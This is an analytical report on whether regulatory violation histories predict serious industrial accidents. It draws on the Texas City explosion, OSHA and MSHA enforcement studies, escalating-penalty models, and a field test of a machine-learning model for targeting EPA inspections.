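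Texas City therefore supports Manuele's objection as it applies to everyday injuries. But it also suggests a reply, because lesser failings that involved the same hazard were warning signs of the disaster. Earlier overfilled towers, faulty gauges and releases from the blowdown system were all evidence that the refinery could not reliably contain flammable liquid.

The Texas City case also weakens the argument that bad managers will have poor records of every kind. Its managers achieved a record low injury rate while process safety got worse. Staff reported 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under one of the site's programs to correct workers' behavior, but that program did not typically cover process safety. Trying hard to reduce one kind of harm can leave another unchanged, or even take attention away from it.

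But the investigators knew about the explosion when they looked for warnings, which makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. In 15 earlier startups, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range without causing an explosion, although it never got as high as it did in March 2005. The panel also found tolerance of serious deviations from safe practice at all five refineries, so that weakness can't explain why the explosion happened at Texas City rather than at one of the other four. It may have put all five at higher risk than other companies' refineries, but measuring that would require comparing the two groups.

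OSHA's records would have given an outsider little evidence of the danger. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA cited the site for 82 serious and three willful violations and collected $77,860 in fines. The most relevant citation, from 1992, concerned the hazard behind the explosion. OSHA classed it as serious and alleged that relief valves in another unit exposed employees to flammable and toxic vapors. It suggested a closed system with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a 1994 settlement, so a count of only the violations that stood would have missed it.

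After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations, many of them breaches of its process safety rules. Many of the violations had probably existed for years, but OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the site, in 1998.

### Chemical accident records

Records from other plants show that the same failure can be harmless or disastrous. In July 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours with its outlet shut while their instruments gave misleading readings, causing an explosion and fire. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled after a new level gauge failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces, but the Board's account mentions no deaths.

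The Board also cites larger collections of accidents. Henry Kister, an expert on distillation towers, reviewed 900 cases of tower malfunctions and found that more problems began at the base than anywhere else, and that half of those involved high liquid levels. British regulators analyzed 718 losses of containment and found that overflow was the second most common cause. These collections identify failures worth watching for, but they include only cases where something went wrong. Calculating how often an overfilled tower leads to a major accident would also require counting the overfilled towers that caused no trouble.

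The EPA's Risk Management Program could provide better evidence. Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file plans with the agency that include an estimate of the worst possible release. BP's plan for Texas City described a release of hydrogen fluoride that could cause serious harm up to 25 miles away, in an area with 550,000 residents. These estimates don't measure how likely such a release is, which can differ greatly between plants with the same worst case.

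In 2007 the EPA and the Wharton School published a study of a decade of accident histories from the program. The trade magazine ISHN cites this study for two items in a list of possible predictors of fatal accidents, a company's financial health and its spending on safety. A lack of money could plausibly lead to both violations and small releases, but neither predictor is itself a violation or a small release. The list gives no figures, so readers can't use it to estimate the risk at a particular plant.

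Researchers could test this directly by following plants that run the same kind of process and comparing the number of later major accidents at those that had a small release with the number at those that had none. They would need to allow for plant size and for how thoroughly each plant reports its releases. They could then check whether small releases from a process predict a major accident in that process better than injury rates do. If small releases were not the better predictor, the reply drawn from Texas City would look much weaker. The evidence described here comes mostly from accident investigations, which can show how a small failure leads to a disaster but not how often.

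### Testing a single lapse

Someone judging a particular lapse can start by listing the steps that would lead to the disaster they fear. They can then look for a safeguard that would have to fail for that disaster to happen and that the lapse weakened or showed to be weak.

Such a safeguard matters because an emergency is more likely to go unchecked without it. Suppose a tower has a gauge, an alarm and an automatic shutoff, and each independently fails one time in ten when needed. All three will fail together in one emergency in 1,000. If the alarm is already broken, the chance rises to one in 100, and if the gauge is broken too, it rises to one in ten. A minor injury, such as a worker's cut hand, does not affect these probabilities.

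Real safeguards are rarely independent. The tower at Texas City had no automatic shutoff, and its gauge, sight glass and a high-level alarm were all out of order on the day of the explosion. Poor maintenance can disable several devices at once, so finding one broken instrument is a reason to suspect the others.

The table below applies the test to five lapses, using an explosion like the one at Texas City as the disaster to be prevented. The first three lapses happened at Texas City, and the last two are invented.

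| Lapse | Path to the disaster | Shared safeguard | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors sign off checks on a faulty gauge | Operators do not see that the tower is overfilling | Level instruments | High |
| The relief-system study is overdue | Nobody learns that the drum is too small | Relief system | High |
| Managers approve trailers without a proper hazard analysis | More people are within range of the blast | Distance from the unit | High for deaths, none for the explosion itself |
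| A worker does not wear gloves | None | None | Low |
| The yearly injury log is late | None | None | Low |

A determined reader can invent a causal path from almost any lapse to almost any disaster. For example, a worker without gloves might cut a hand and distract an operator at a critical moment. The path should therefore be short, and each step should have happened before at the plant or a similar one.

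A reader can also dismiss a real path too quickly. BP's own hazard reviews had ruled out overfilling the tower as a credible scenario, and the industry's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of excess pressure without including it. Anyone who relied on either source would have dismissed the faulty gauge as unimportant. Records of past accidents, such as the one at Milford Haven, would have been a better guide.

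A lapse that could not lead to the disaster may still be a sign of careless management, as violations of other regulators' rules seemed to be at paper mills. It deserves less weight, because the Texas City refinery had good results on everyday injuries but poor control of explosion hazards. A lapse that could clearly lead to the disaster, such as overfilling a tower during startup, is worth fixing, but it does not distinguish one refinery from the others if most do the same.

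## Allowing for the effect of enforcement on the record

A citation may lead a plant to fix a hazard before it causes a disaster. If OSHA had cited the faulty gauge at Texas City and BP had replaced it, the citation would have stayed on the refinery's record after the hazard was gone. A citation can therefore be a sign that a plant is dangerous and also make it safer. A study that compares cited plants with uncited ones measures these two opposing effects together.

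Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 plants. The 400 badly run plants each have a 12 percent chance of a serious accident in the next year, and the 600 well-run plants each have a 4 percent chance. Inspectors cite most of the badly run plants and a quarter of the well-run ones. The table shows the expected number of accidents if citations have no effect, and if a citation halves a plant's risk.

| | Plants | Accidents if citations change nothing | Accidents if citations halve the risk |
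|---|---|---|---|
| Badly run, cited | 350 | 42 | 21 |
| Well run, cited | 150 | 6 | 3 |
| Badly run, not cited | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Well run, not cited | 450 | 18 | 18 |
| All cited | 500 | 48 (9.6%) | 24 (4.8%) |
| All not cited | 500 | 24 (4.8%) | 24 (4.8%) |

If citations change nothing, cited plants have twice the risk of the others. If citations halve the risk, the two groups have the same accident rate, and a researcher would find no link between citations and accidents, although inspectors were good at spotting bad plants. In general,

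observed risk ratio = underlying risk ratio × (1 − share of risk that a citation removes)

Here the observed ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If citations removed 60 percent of the risk, it would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and cited plants would look safer than the rest. The finding that construction firms with a recent death had fewer deaths afterward could have a similar explanation.

The 4.8 percent figure is the right one for forecasting accidents at a plant that has already responded to its citation, but someone who wants to know how the plant's managers behave when nobody corrects them needs the 9.6 percent figure.

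### What inspections do to injury rates

The size of the correction depends on how much enforcement reduces harm, which is hard to measure. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, addressed this by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained why ordinary comparisons mislead, even aside from the many inspections that follow accidents or complaints. Injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector visits. Inspectors also often make employers keep better records, which can make injuries seem to increase. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than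 doubled.

Levine and his colleagues therefore counted workers' compensation claims instead of entries in OSHA injury logs. They compared 409 firms that the agency had picked at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost fell by 26 percent, relative to the comparison firms. The reductions seemed to last at least five years.

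The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms because they did not know which firms had been in the draw. The Department of Labor's review therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied a federal program called site-specific targeting. From 1999, OSHA used employers' own injury reports to put workplaces above a certain injury rate on its primary inspection list. A workplace just above the cutoff should be much like one just below it, except that OSHA is more likely to inspect it. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a programmed inspection by 22.7 percentage points. The effect of one inspection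 is then

drop in the injury rate at the cutoff ÷ rise in the chance of an inspection

Li and Singleton estimated this effect at 1.6 fewer cases per 100 full-time workers, or about 20 percent of the average rate. These were cases in which an injured worker missed work, changed jobs or had restricted duties.

The estimate rose to 2.2 cases when they treated a citation, instead of an inspection, as the cause. It rose because crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a citation by less than it raised the chance of an inspection, so the calculation divides much the same drop in injuries by a smaller number. The higher estimate therefore doesn't show that inspections with citations work better than inspections without citations.

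The 20 percent figure is also less certain because a broader injury rate, which adds deaths and cases that needed only medical treatment, fell by just 0.6 cases, a change that was not statistically significant. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections may have made some injuries less severe, so that they needed treatment but not restricted duties. Employers could also have started classifying similar injuries differently.

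The Department of Labor's *The Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration Site Specific Targeting* (2014) covers the same program. It used both a random draw and a cutoff, and found no statistically significant effect with either method. But the results ruled out only reductions of more than 2.9 cases, or 40 percent, over three years, so the study could easily have missed a true reduction of 10 or 20 percent. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, likewise warn against reading the result as proof that enforcement had no benefit.

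| Source | Comparison | Change in injuries after an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Randomly inspected firms and matched firms | 9.4% fewer |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces just above and just below a cutoff | About 20% fewer cases with lost or restricted work |
| Department of Labor | Random draw and cutoff | No significant effect, but a reduction of up to 40% is possible |

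Part of the disagreement is therefore about precision. Li and Singleton pooled 11 years of starting data, and when they kept only the 2007 data that Peto and colleagues had used, they also found a small, non-significant effect. The workplaces also differed. Levine's single-site firms averaged about 34 employees, whereas the federal program covered larger workplaces with high injury rates. A small firm may have more to learn from an inspector than a large one with its own safety staff. The federal studies also relied on injury logs, so better record-keeping after an inspection could have hidden some of the improvement.

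Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a larger federal lottery, which suggests an even smaller effect of around 3 percent.

Enforcement effects of this size can hide only a weak link between violations and later injuries. If a citation reduces injury risk by 9.4 percent and a study finds no link between citations and injuries, the cited workplaces would have had 1 ÷ 0.906, or 1.10, times the risk of the others without the citations. With a 20 percent reduction, the ratio would be 1.25. Isolated violations had no significant association with later accidents among US manufacturers. They could be slightly better predictors than that result suggests, but enforcement effects of this size could not hide a doubling of risk. These estimates are for injuries, and the effect on deaths could be different.

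### Which mine citations precede fewer injuries

At mines, the apparent effect depends on which kinds of violation inspectors cite. Yorio and colleagues sorted MSHA's standards by what each requires of a mine's management. They related citations in one year to reportable injuries in the next at more than 13,000 mines, controlling for the number of employees, their average hours and the previous year's injuries.

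| One more citation of this kind | Injuries the next year, 2003–2005 | Injuries the next year, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 1.5% fewer | 0.2% fewer |
| Significant and substantial | 0.8% fewer | 0.3% fewer |
| High negligence or reckless disregard | 1.0% fewer | 0.3% fewer |
| No adequate safety plan | 4.5% fewer | 4.8% fewer |
| Failure to check for hazards | 4.4% fewer | 5.8% fewer |
| Failure to follow up an accident or a worker's hearing loss | 18.5% fewer | 10.1% fewer |

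The 18 percent at the top of the study's range comes from the last row. That row covers only two standards, and inspectors issued about one such citation a year for every 50 mines, so it accounts for very little of the overall effect of enforcement. The effect per citation in the first row is small, but it applies to far more citations. The average mine received 11 a year in 2003–2005. If each reduced injuries by 1.5 percent, together they would reduce them by 15 percent (1 − 0.985¹¹). The same calculation for 2006–2010, with 14 citations a year, gives only 3 percent.

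Yorio and colleagues think that citations about planning and checking may work better because managers learn from them how to prevent accidents, while a citation for an unguarded machine identifies only one hazard. This is plausible, but mines don't receive citations at random. A mine cited for failing to follow up an accident has usually just had one, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway. Controlling for the previous year's injuries removes only part of this problem.

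The study also illustrates how the two effects of a citation can cancel out. Yorio and colleagues suggest that the weak result for citations in general could mean that MSHA is citing the right mines, those with little motivation to improve safety. They also compare mines with equal numbers of past injuries, which already accounts for some of the differences in danger that citations would otherwise reveal. So the small negative link doesn't show that heavily cited mines are safer.

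### Breaking the same rule again

If citations make firms fix the specific problem inspectors found, firms should become less likely to break the same rule, but not necessarily other rules. Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, tested this with OSHA records for 2,965 publicly traded US manufacturers. They related each firm's total earlier violations to its violations per 10,000 employees in a later year, controlling for industry, state, number of inspections and several financial measures.

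| Later violations | Yearly average per 10,000 employees | Change for each additional past violation |
|---|---|---|
| Of the same clause | 0.034 | 7% lower |
| Of other clauses | 1.099 | 3% higher |
| All | 1.133 | 2% higher |

Fan and colleagues conclude that firms correct what inspectors cite but do not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. For example, a firm cited for having no procedure for storing hazardous materials might write one but not train anyone to follow it.

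The pattern also fits the two effects of a citation. For the same clause, the pressure to fix the violation outweighs what the violation reveals about the firm. For other clauses, the pressure is weaker, so a past violation is mainly a sign that the firm is more likely than others to break rules. It is therefore only limited reassurance when a firm stops breaking one rule. Violations of the same clause were only 3 percent of the total, so reducing them by 7 percent prevented very few violations.

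Recent violations were much more informative. One additional violation in the previous year was associated with 0.46 more violations of other clauses per 10,000 employees, an increase of about 42 percent over the average.

The link between past and later violations was also weaker at firms that had paid larger fines. Fan and colleagues estimate that if the average fine exceeded $10,828, more past violations would predict fewer later ones. Few firms had paid fines that large, and the average was only about $1,700, so the threshold is largely an extrapolation. Still, the estimate suggests that the same violation history can predict more violations when penalties are weak and fewer when they are strong.

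### Why a small fine can deter

Many firms comply with rules even when inspections are rare and fines are much lower than the cost of complying. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed that they do so because penalties depend on a firm's history. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model and reports a laboratory test of it.

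The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict one. In Cason and Gangadharan's version, it inspects 20 percent of the lenient group each period and fines violators 50, while it inspects half of the strict group and fines violators 300. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. If an inspector finds it complying there, it has a 90 percent chance of moving back.

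Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period. In the strict group, the expected fine is 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate the rules and save 50. But complying gives it a 45 percent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning to the lenient group, where it can violate at an expected cost of 10 per period.

The table shows the expected total cost for a firm now in the strict group, if the firm gives each period's costs 90 percent of the weight it gives the previous period's.

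| Policy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 |
| Never comply | 1,500 |
| Violate in the lenient group, comply in the strict group | 877 |

The third policy is cheapest. A firm that follows it expects to pay 599 in total if it starts in the lenient group, 277 less than if it starts in the strict group. A 45 percent chance of that saving one period later is worth 0.45 × 277 × 0.9, or about 112, which is more than the extra 50 the firm spends by complying.

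A firm needs a good enough chance of release for compliance to be worthwhile. If a complying firm had only a 10 percent chance of release after an inspection, the third policy would cost 1,737 and the firm would do better never to comply.

The small fine in the lenient group does not make this firm comply there, but it comes with a transfer to the strict group, where the firm does comply. Over time, the firm spends about 31 percent of periods in the strict group and pays an average of only 7 per period in fines. If the fines were the same but the firm could not be released from the strict group, it would never comply.

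Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students, who earned more money if they chose well. With the numbers above, the model predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one. The students responded to the incentives less sharply than predicted, complying 11 percent of the time in the lenient group and 63 percent in the strict group.

In the model, violations predict compliance one period ahead, the opposite of how a violation history is usually read. If two firms both face a compliance cost of 200, the one that inspectors have just caught will comply next period, while the one with a clean recent record will violate.

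High compliance under small fines has other explanations. *Regulatory dealing*, for instance, proposes that regulators tolerate some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. If so, a short record might reflect a bargain with the regulator rather than good conduct.

### Escalating penalties for air polluters

The EPA's high priority violator status works much like Harrington's strict group. Blundell and colleagues give the example of a Texas oil refinery with a record of minor releases. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have been open, causing a leak of benzene and other pollutants, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, regulators doubled the fine because of its status. The refinery's high priority status ended in 2013, after it had invested twice in pollution control.

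A simple two-period case in Blundell and colleagues' appendix shows why such escalation can work with few fines. A plant has a violation in the first period and can invest to fix it. Inspections always reveal violations, and the regulator would prefer not to impose fines. Suppose the investment costs $100,000 and has an 80 percent chance of fixing the violation, and the plant has a 50 percent chance of a new violation in the second period. The regulator could use any of three rules.

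| When the regulator fines the plant | Smallest fine that makes investing worthwhile | Expected fines if the plant invests |
|---|---|---|
| In both periods, for each unresolved violation | $125,000 per violation | $212,500 |
| Only when two violations are unresolved | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| In the second period, only if it had a violation and did not invest | $100,000 | $0 |

Under the first rule, investing has an 80 percent chance of avoiding one fine in the second period, so the fine must be at least $125,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.8). But the plant is also fined for the original violation before it has had a chance to fix it. The second rule removes that early fine. Investing lowers the chance of having two unresolved violations from 50 to 10 percent, so the fine must be at least $250,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.4). Under the third rule, the fine depends on what the plant did earlier, and a plant that invests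 pays nothing even if the repair fails.

To estimate the value of escalation, Blundell and colleagues used 2.3 million quarterly records from industrial plants between 2007 and 2013. They estimated how regulators inspect, fine and reclassify plants with different histories. They then assumed that each plant weighs the cost of investing in pollution control against the inspections, fines and loss of reputation it can expect if it does not invest. They inferred these costs from when plants invested. Assuming the same costs for every plant, they estimated that one quarter as a high priority violator is as costly as a $10,900 fine.

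Blundell and colleagues then simulated a system in which all violators face the same fines, whatever their status. In the published results, pollution damages would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed constant. Keeping damages constant would require 519 percent more in fines. In an earlier version of the study, with nearly the same increase in damages, there would be almost 23 times as many high priority violators.

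These figures depend on the model, because no one has observed what happens when escalation is abolished. The data also did not record investments directly, so Blundell and colleagues inferred them mainly from regulators' notes that a plant had resolved a major violation. When they checked this against Texas records, they found that among plants in both datasets, only 45 percent of the inferred investments came within a year of the installation of a pollution control device. Some of the rest may have been other kinds of improvement, but the estimate of 164 percent is much less certain than its precision suggests.

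More direct evidence comes from Florida, where penalties for high priority violators rose after the EPA criticized the regulators in 2012 for being too lenient. Penalties for other plants changed little. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, compared Florida's plants with plants in nearby states and found that compliance improved even at plants that were not high priority violators. Emissions fell by about 31 percent. These results are consistent with plants trying to avoid the stricter treatment, although Blundell does not rule out other explanations.

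He also found that among violators likely to become high priority violators, those given that status were more likely to be in compliance a year later, the opposite of what someone might predict from the label alone.

### Where no penalty follows

A violation history gathered under escalating penalties may predict quite different behavior where violations have no consequences. It isn't clear whether past violations would be a stronger or weaker sign of serious violations to come in that setting.

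Violation histories could be stronger predictors without enforcement because nothing would push the violator to improve. In the two-period case, a plant that faces the right fine invests, and its first violation has a 20 percent chance of remaining unresolved. Without fines, the plant has no reason to invest, so the violation is certain to remain unresolved. In the example at the start of this section, cited plants would have twice the accident risk of the others if citations changed nothing.

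But violations would also become more common, which would make each one less informative. In the strict group of Harrington's model, a firm with a compliance cost of 200 complies and one with a cost of 375 does not, so a violation identifies the firm that is harder to deter. If neither firm faced any penalty, both would always violate, and their records would look the same.

A clean record could lose value for the same reason. Shimshack and Ward found that one more sanction deters ten times as many water pollution violations when regulators aim it at infrequent violators. This is because regulators can maintain the threat against these plants with few sanctions, not because the plants are especially sensitive to penalties. A plant that has complied for years under such a threat might not do so without it, and its record would look the same as that of a plant that would comply anyway.

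What followed a violation in the original data is therefore worth checking before applying a result to another setting. An OSHA citation brings a fine and an order to fix the hazard, and a later violation of the same rule can bring a larger fine. A likelihood ratio from those records may be too high or too low for an organization that faces no such consequences. Researchers could learn more from changes like Florida's by testing whether plants' earlier records predicted later violations equally well before and after the penalties rose.

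## Choosing whom to inspect by violation history

Most regulators can visit only a small share of the sites they oversee, so they use past records to choose among them. Some follow fixed rules that automatically require extra inspections after certain violations. Others rank sites with statistical models. Employers can understand a fixed rule more easily, but researchers have tested the models far more thoroughly.

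### OSHA's severe violators

OSHA's best-known fixed rule is the Severe Violator Enforcement Program, which began in June 2010. According to OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022), the agency's instructions to its staff, an employer enters the program if a single inspection leads to any one of these results:

- at least one willful violation, repeat violation or failure to abate that relates directly to a death, or to an accident that put three or more employees in the hospital
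- at least two willful violations, repeat violations or failures to abate that involve high-gravity hazards, even without an accident
- "egregious" enforcement, such as a separate citation for each instance of a violation

OSHA does not add up violations from different inspections when deciding which companies enter the program. A company with two high-gravity repeat violations in one inspection enters, while a company with one such violation in each of ten inspections does not. An employer's history matters only indirectly, through repeat violations and failures to abate. The rule therefore makes little use of persistent violations over several years, which predicted higher accident rates among US manufacturers.

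Once the citation is final, OSHA must inspect the employer again within two years, even if the employer has proved that it fixed the violations. If officials suspect a wider problem, they also inspect the company's similar workplaces, or ten chosen at random if there are more than ten. OSHA publishes the list of severe violators every quarter. In settlements, it can ask for an outside safety consultant, quarterly injury logs or a list of current building sites. But OSHA has no power to shut down a dangerous workplace, as *OSHA's Wall of Shame* (Feldman and Silverstein, 2016) points out.

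An employer can leave the program three years after it shows that it has corrected the violations. By then it must have paid its fines, met the terms of any settlement, had a follow-up inspection and received no further serious citations for related hazards. It can shorten the term to two years by setting up a safety management system that an independent expert verifies.

OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program replaced the Enhanced Enforcement Program, which also relied on employers' compliance histories but had broader criteria. So many employers qualified for the earlier program that OSHA could not keep up, according to the agency's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013). In 2009 the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA had not properly followed up on most qualifying cases, had missed some, and had made little effort to check companies' other sites.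 In response, OSHA narrowed the criteria for the new program, and 191 inspections met them by the end of September 2011.

### What the severe violator list has achieved

OSHA struggled to reinspect even the employers on the shorter list. By February 2012, it had completed 39 follow-up inspections and given up on 56, mostly because the employer had closed the site or finished the work. It had given up on 75 percent of these follow-ups in construction, compared with 15 percent in other industries. Many of the construction firms were tiny and moved from job to job. Feldman and Silverstein found the same problem in 2016, when OSHA had not reinspected 167 of the 523 listed employers, nearly all of them construction firms. OSHA was therefore least able to follow up in construction, the one industry where serious violations "probably" predict deaths.

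None of the completed follow-ups led to a new severe violator case, and OSHA counted this as a sign of success. But the result does not cover employers that inspectors could not find, and a follow-up that found only one high-gravity repeat violation would not have met the criteria for a new case.

OSHA's figures also include a small test of whether bad violations at one site predict bad violations at another. By September 2011, the agency had inspected 21 related workplaces of seven severe violators, and two of these inspections, about 10 percent, met the program's criteria. Of the tens of thousands of OSHA inspections in fiscal year 2011, only 150 met them. The gap is large, but officials had chosen these companies because they suspected a wider problem. A violation at a second site can also count as a repeat of one at the first, which makes the criteria easier to meet.

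The program can fail by leaving a dangerous employer off its list or by listing one without preventing later deaths. Nebraska Railcar Cleaning Services and its majority owner's other businesses had received citations since 2005, including one in 2013 over a fire risk from oil storage tanks. The company stayed off the list partly because the original criteria covered only certain high-priority hazards, such as falls and amputations. OSHA added it after a tank car exploded in 2015 and killed two workers. Atlantic Drain Service had been on the list since 2012, but two of its laborers died in a flooded trench in Boston in 2016.

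The original criteria also brought in few chemical plants. Only one of the first 191 cases entered under the criterion for releases of highly hazardous chemicals, which required three violations. OSHA dropped the limits on hazard type in 2022. Doug Parker, who then led the agency, expected the changes to add 80 to 100 employers a year to a list of roughly 500, according to Construction Dive.

It isn't clear whether the program prevents injuries. OSHA's 2013 review counted inspections and settlements. Thomas Kochan, a professor at MIT, told Feldman and Silverstein in 2016 that nobody had done a really good objective evaluation. Researchers could compare listed employers with those that narrowly missed the criteria, such as employers with one high-gravity repeat violation instead of two. They would have to measure injuries rather than deaths, because deaths are too rare.

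The 2022 instructions apply until OSHA cancels or replaces them. In Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*, a former Labor Department lawyer expected OSHA to keep targeting hazards such as heat, although the agency had expanded fine reductions for smaller employers. Smaller fines would not by themselves keep an employer out of the program, because entry depends on the type of violation.

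### Patterns of violations at mines

MSHA has a stronger power than OSHA. Under the Mine Act of 1977, it can notify a mine operator that the mine has a pattern of significant and substantial violations. If an inspector finds another such violation within 90 days, MSHA must order miners out of the affected area until the operator has fixed it. Each later such violation brings another withdrawal order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds no such violations. These orders can stop production and cost an operator far more than a fine.

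For more than three decades, MSHA never used this power successfully. Its first regulations for it, issued in 1990, added a warning stage in which an operator could avoid the notice by reducing its violations. They also counted only violations that had become final, so operators could delay the process by contesting citations.

In December 2007, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) warned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia that it had a potential pattern of violations. The mine's rate of significant and substantial violations then fell enough for it to avoid a pattern notice. In 2009 inspectors issued 515 citations and orders there, including 48 withdrawal orders for violations that the operator knew about or should have known about. MSHA later put the mine's rate of such orders at nearly 19 times the national rate. But an error in the agency's screening software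 kept the mine off the 2009 list of potential patterns. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners.

The count of 515 is weak evidence by itself, because a large underground coal mine gets many hours of inspection. The withdrawal orders are stronger evidence, since few mines receive so many. It's uncertain whether a pattern notice would have prevented the explosion, because the mine had already satisfied one warning by improving briefly.

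In September 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general published an audit titled *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority*. The inspector general also found that MSHA, short of staff, had limited how many qualifying mines each district would monitor. The Enhanced Enforcement Program had failed for a similar reason.

MSHA issued its first lasting pattern notices in 2011. In 2013 it abolished the warning stage and began counting violations that operators were still contesting. The Mine Act gives MSHA the power to issue these notices, so only Congress can repeal it, but MSHA can change the criteria it uses to screen mines.

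### A contest between a model and EPA staff

The best field test of a statistical model comes from hazardous waste enforcement. In 2015 the EPA and the University of Chicago's E&E Lab began working together on ways to improve enforcement, including a model to predict where an inspection would uncover a severe violation. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018), a set of slides by the lab's director, describes the method and early results.

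The researchers used tens of thousands of variables, including each facility's location, industry and record under hazardous-waste and other environmental laws. They trained the model on data from 2000 to 2013 and used it to predict which facilities would have severe violations in 2014. In this historical test, choosing inspections by predicted risk detected 50 percent more severe violations. The later paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, estimates a 46 percent increase in the hit rate.

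These estimates had a serious weakness because the data covered only about 2 percent of sites, and inspectors had not picked those at random. Suppose inspectors visit small metal-plating shops only after complaints, and find severe violations at 40 percent of those they visit. A model without data on complaints would rate every small plating shop as risky, even if only 5 percent of the unvisited shops had severe violations. Its predictions would look accurate when tested on past inspections, but inspectors who followed them would visit many shops without severe violations.

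EPA staff also had doubts, so the E&E Lab proposed what it calls a "horse race". Over several years, EPA staff chose half of the facilities to inspect and the model's rankings determined the other half, according to a seminar abstract from Bay Area Science. All the facilities were large generators of hazardous waste eligible for inspection in the year they were chosen.

| Test | Increase in hit rate from using the model |
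|---|---|
| Historical data, paper's abstract | 46% |
| Field test, early results (40 percent against 22 percent) | About 80% |
| Field test, paper's abstract | 79% |

The field test is much better evidence than the historical one, because inspectors visited the sites that the model ranked as risky. The gain was also larger than expected, possibly because the model could identify bad sites in the field that staff would have overlooked, while the historical test included only sites that inspectors had already picked.

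An earlier forecast was probably too high. Data Science for Social Good, a program whose summer project was an early version of the model, projected that better targeting would reduce pollution by 960,000 tons a year instead of 340,000. If the reduction is proportional to the hit rate, the hit rate would nearly triple. Some forecasts from past inspections therefore seem to have been too high and others too low.

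Greenstone calculated that the EPA could have found another 214 severe violators with the roughly 1,190 inspections it made in fiscal year 2017 (1,190 × (0.40 − 0.22)), or the same number as before with 535 fewer inspections. Both figures assume that the model's hit rate would stay at 40 percent if it selected every site. But the model selected only half of the sites in the test, and the additional sites would come from further down its ranking, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

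"Severe violation" may also cover more than "significant noncompliance" does. EPA staff found severe violations at 22 percent of the sites they chose, but only 7 percent of the large generators that federal and state inspectors visited from 2020 to 2024 were significant noncompliers. Some of this gap could instead come from differences in how inspectors choose sites and how thoroughly they inspect them.

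The model's inputs included past violations, but neither the slides nor the paper's abstract reports how much they contributed. The 79 percent gain is therefore evidence for combining many kinds of information, and it could come more from industry or the amount of waste than from violation history. The researchers could check by training a second model without past violations and comparing the two hit rates.

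The EPA has since adopted the model for its hazardous-waste program nationwide. The E&E Lab's account of the rollout gives no hit rate for later years, and the model may have performed differently then. Choosing better sites also does not ensure that inspectors reach all of them. According to Borst, the EPA's inspector general found that about a fifth of large generators had no inspection from 2020 to 2024.

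### Water and air inspections

Hino, Benami and Brooks had proposed similar targeting for water inspections in 2018. They estimated from existing records, not a field test, that inspectors could detect over seven times as many violations, so the same doubt about uninspected sites applies. Agencies would probably gain less in practice, because states carry out many of the inspections and cannot freely move staff to where predicted risk is highest.

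*The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project in the Winter 2026 funding round of the research network J-PAL, is a planned randomized trial of how inspectors use predictions about air pollution. The EPA asked for a Clean Air Act model, which the researchers estimate could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations. They propose to give inspectors access to the model's predictions in stages and to survey them before and after.

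The hazardous-waste contest tested whether the model picked better sites than staff did, but inspectors who only receive a prediction can ignore it. If they don't trust the model, they will find few extra violations even when its predictions are good. The researchers also plan to use satellite data to measure the effect on pollution. Satellites can observe plants that nobody inspects, so these measurements should depend less on inspectors' choices than violation records do.

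### Injuries prevented by OSHA inspections

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) measures how many injuries inspections prevent, which is closer to OSHA's purpose than a hit rate. It studies site-specific targeting, the program that used employers' reported injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect.

Each year OSHA put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. Local offices often lacked the staff to visit them all, so software picked some at random. Researchers compared the workplaces picked from the 2001 to 2010 lists with others on the same lists. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 injuries that would have kept a worker off the job for at least a day over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

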